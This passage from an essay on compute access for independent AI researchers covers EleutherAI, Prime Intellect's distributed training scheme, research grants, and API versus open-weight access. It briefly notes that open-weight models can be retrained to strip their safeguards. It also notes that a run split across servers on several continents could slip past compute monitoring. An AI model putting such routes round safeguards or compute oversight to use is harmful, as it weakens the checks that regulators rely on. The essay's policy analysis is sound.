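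More compute may also be the wrong kind of help. Gelles and colleagues, whose respondents worried more about people and data than about compute, warn that subsidising compute alone could worsen inequality. A university with plenty of students can make better use of 10,000 free hours of compute than someone who can work only in the evenings.

### Volunteers and borrowed machines

EleutherAI shows what people without a common employer can do with donated compute. It began in July 2020 as a discussion group on the chat service Discord that anyone could join. Google gave it access to chips through a research programme, and in 2021 volunteers released GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, close to what a British Gateway award could supply today.

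EleutherAI later became a nonprofit institute with paid staff. It built the Pythia models, including the one-billion-parameter version that Khandelwal and colleagues used in their timing tests. Frontier labs rarely publish anything comparable to the 154 snapshots that EleutherAI released from each model's training, which let researchers see when a model learned or memorised something.

A newcomer could help without a degree, but had to impress the people who controlled the donated machines. Access also depended on the donors. The volunteers wanted to train a language model, a goal that a cloud company could easily understand. A group that wanted to build CogPrime might have found it much harder to get chips.

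EleutherAI's founders argued that open models would help safety research. One of them, Connor Leahy, later became a prominent campaigner for international limits on AI development. His change of position shows that someone can value open research on today's models and still fear future ones, though it does not prove that releasing GPT-J was a mistake.

Volunteers can also combine machines that they own or rent, but communication between them is slow. In ordinary training, each chip works on different examples, and the chips share their proposed changes to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, a full set of changes is about 40 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit home connection would take 53 minutes, and training needs many thousands of steps.

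The company Prime Intellect used a way around this for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model finished in November 2024:

1. Each site trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps without contacting the others.
2. It compared the result with the copy it had started from.
3. It compressed the differences to a quarter of their usual size and shared them with the other sites.
4. All the sites averaged the differences, updated their copies and started again.

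Sharing once every 100 steps and compressing the numbers cut the traffic 400-fold. Thirty contributors supplied machines on three continents, and the finished model was roughly as capable as Meta's Llama 2 models from the year before. But each contribution was a server with eight H100s, which would cost $480 a day to rent at $2.50 per chip per hour. Someone with $20,000 could take part for six weeks, but would be helping to train a model that others had designed.

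The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a three-hundredth of GPT-4's total but still enough to worry people who want limits. Each server had only half the number of chips that would trigger monitoring under the proposed agreement. The run as a whole would need monitoring, but inspectors would first have to discover that servers on three continents were part of the same run.

### Grants and access for individuals

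Independent safety researchers can ask the Long-Term Future Fund to cover salary, equipment, conference and computing costs. People who receive grants privately may run into tax problems, for example if the money arrives in one year and the conference it pays for takes place in the next.

Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety research is more generous. In 2026 it offered a salary and about $15,000 a month for compute, and did not require a doctorate. But applicants needed permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, which would again have been a problem for Arnaudov.

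Credits for using existing models are much smaller. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000, less than half of what the median OpenAI researcher uses in a day at list prices. These credits can still pay for thousands of short test questions, enough for some useful studies of how a model behaves.

Such schemes also let companies choose their own critics. A researcher who depends on a company's credits may hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass the company, even if nobody applies pressure. Funding from governments or independent foundations would avoid that problem, but the large public programmes require applicants to have an institutional affiliation.

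### Studying powerful systems without building them

Many people who want fewer groups building AGI would still welcome more outside critics. They disagree with supporters of closing the gap about whether access for study and criticism can be widened without also helping more people build the most capable systems. Whether that is possible depends on what outsiders receive.

Access through an API is the easiest case. A critic can test how a model behaves, and the company can watch for misuse and withdraw access. But the critic can't be sure the company will supply the same model later.

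Open weights allow much deeper study, but a developer can't take them back, and others can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. These risks matter little for Pythia, which is old and weak. For a much more capable model, a lab could let trusted outsiders examine the weights on its own machines. The lab would then have to decide whom to trust, and an independent researcher could again lose out to someone with a university affiliation.

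At present, modest grants of compute let researchers study AI systems without giving them much ability to build powerful ones. A Gateway award provides about 1.4 × 10²² operations, so retraining GPT-4 with its original methods would take about 1,400 awards. That number will fall as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a single award could train a model as capable as GPT-4 after little more than three years.

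How much the falling cost matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that an outsider will overtake everyone else, small grants remain safe, because the frontier labs will also have advanced. If the worry is that someone will gain a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, keeping grants small only postpones the problem, because the cost of reaching that ability is falling.

In research on new methods, explaining networks can't be separated from improving them. A paper that explains why one network learns from fewer examples than another also shows readers how to build a better network. Frontier labs may gain the most from such an idea, so an independent researcher could speed up the race between them without training a dangerous model.

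A safety researcher who wants to test existing models can accept most of these restrictions, but Goertzel and Arnaudov can't, because they want to learn how to build a general mind, and anything that helps them learn this also helps them build one.
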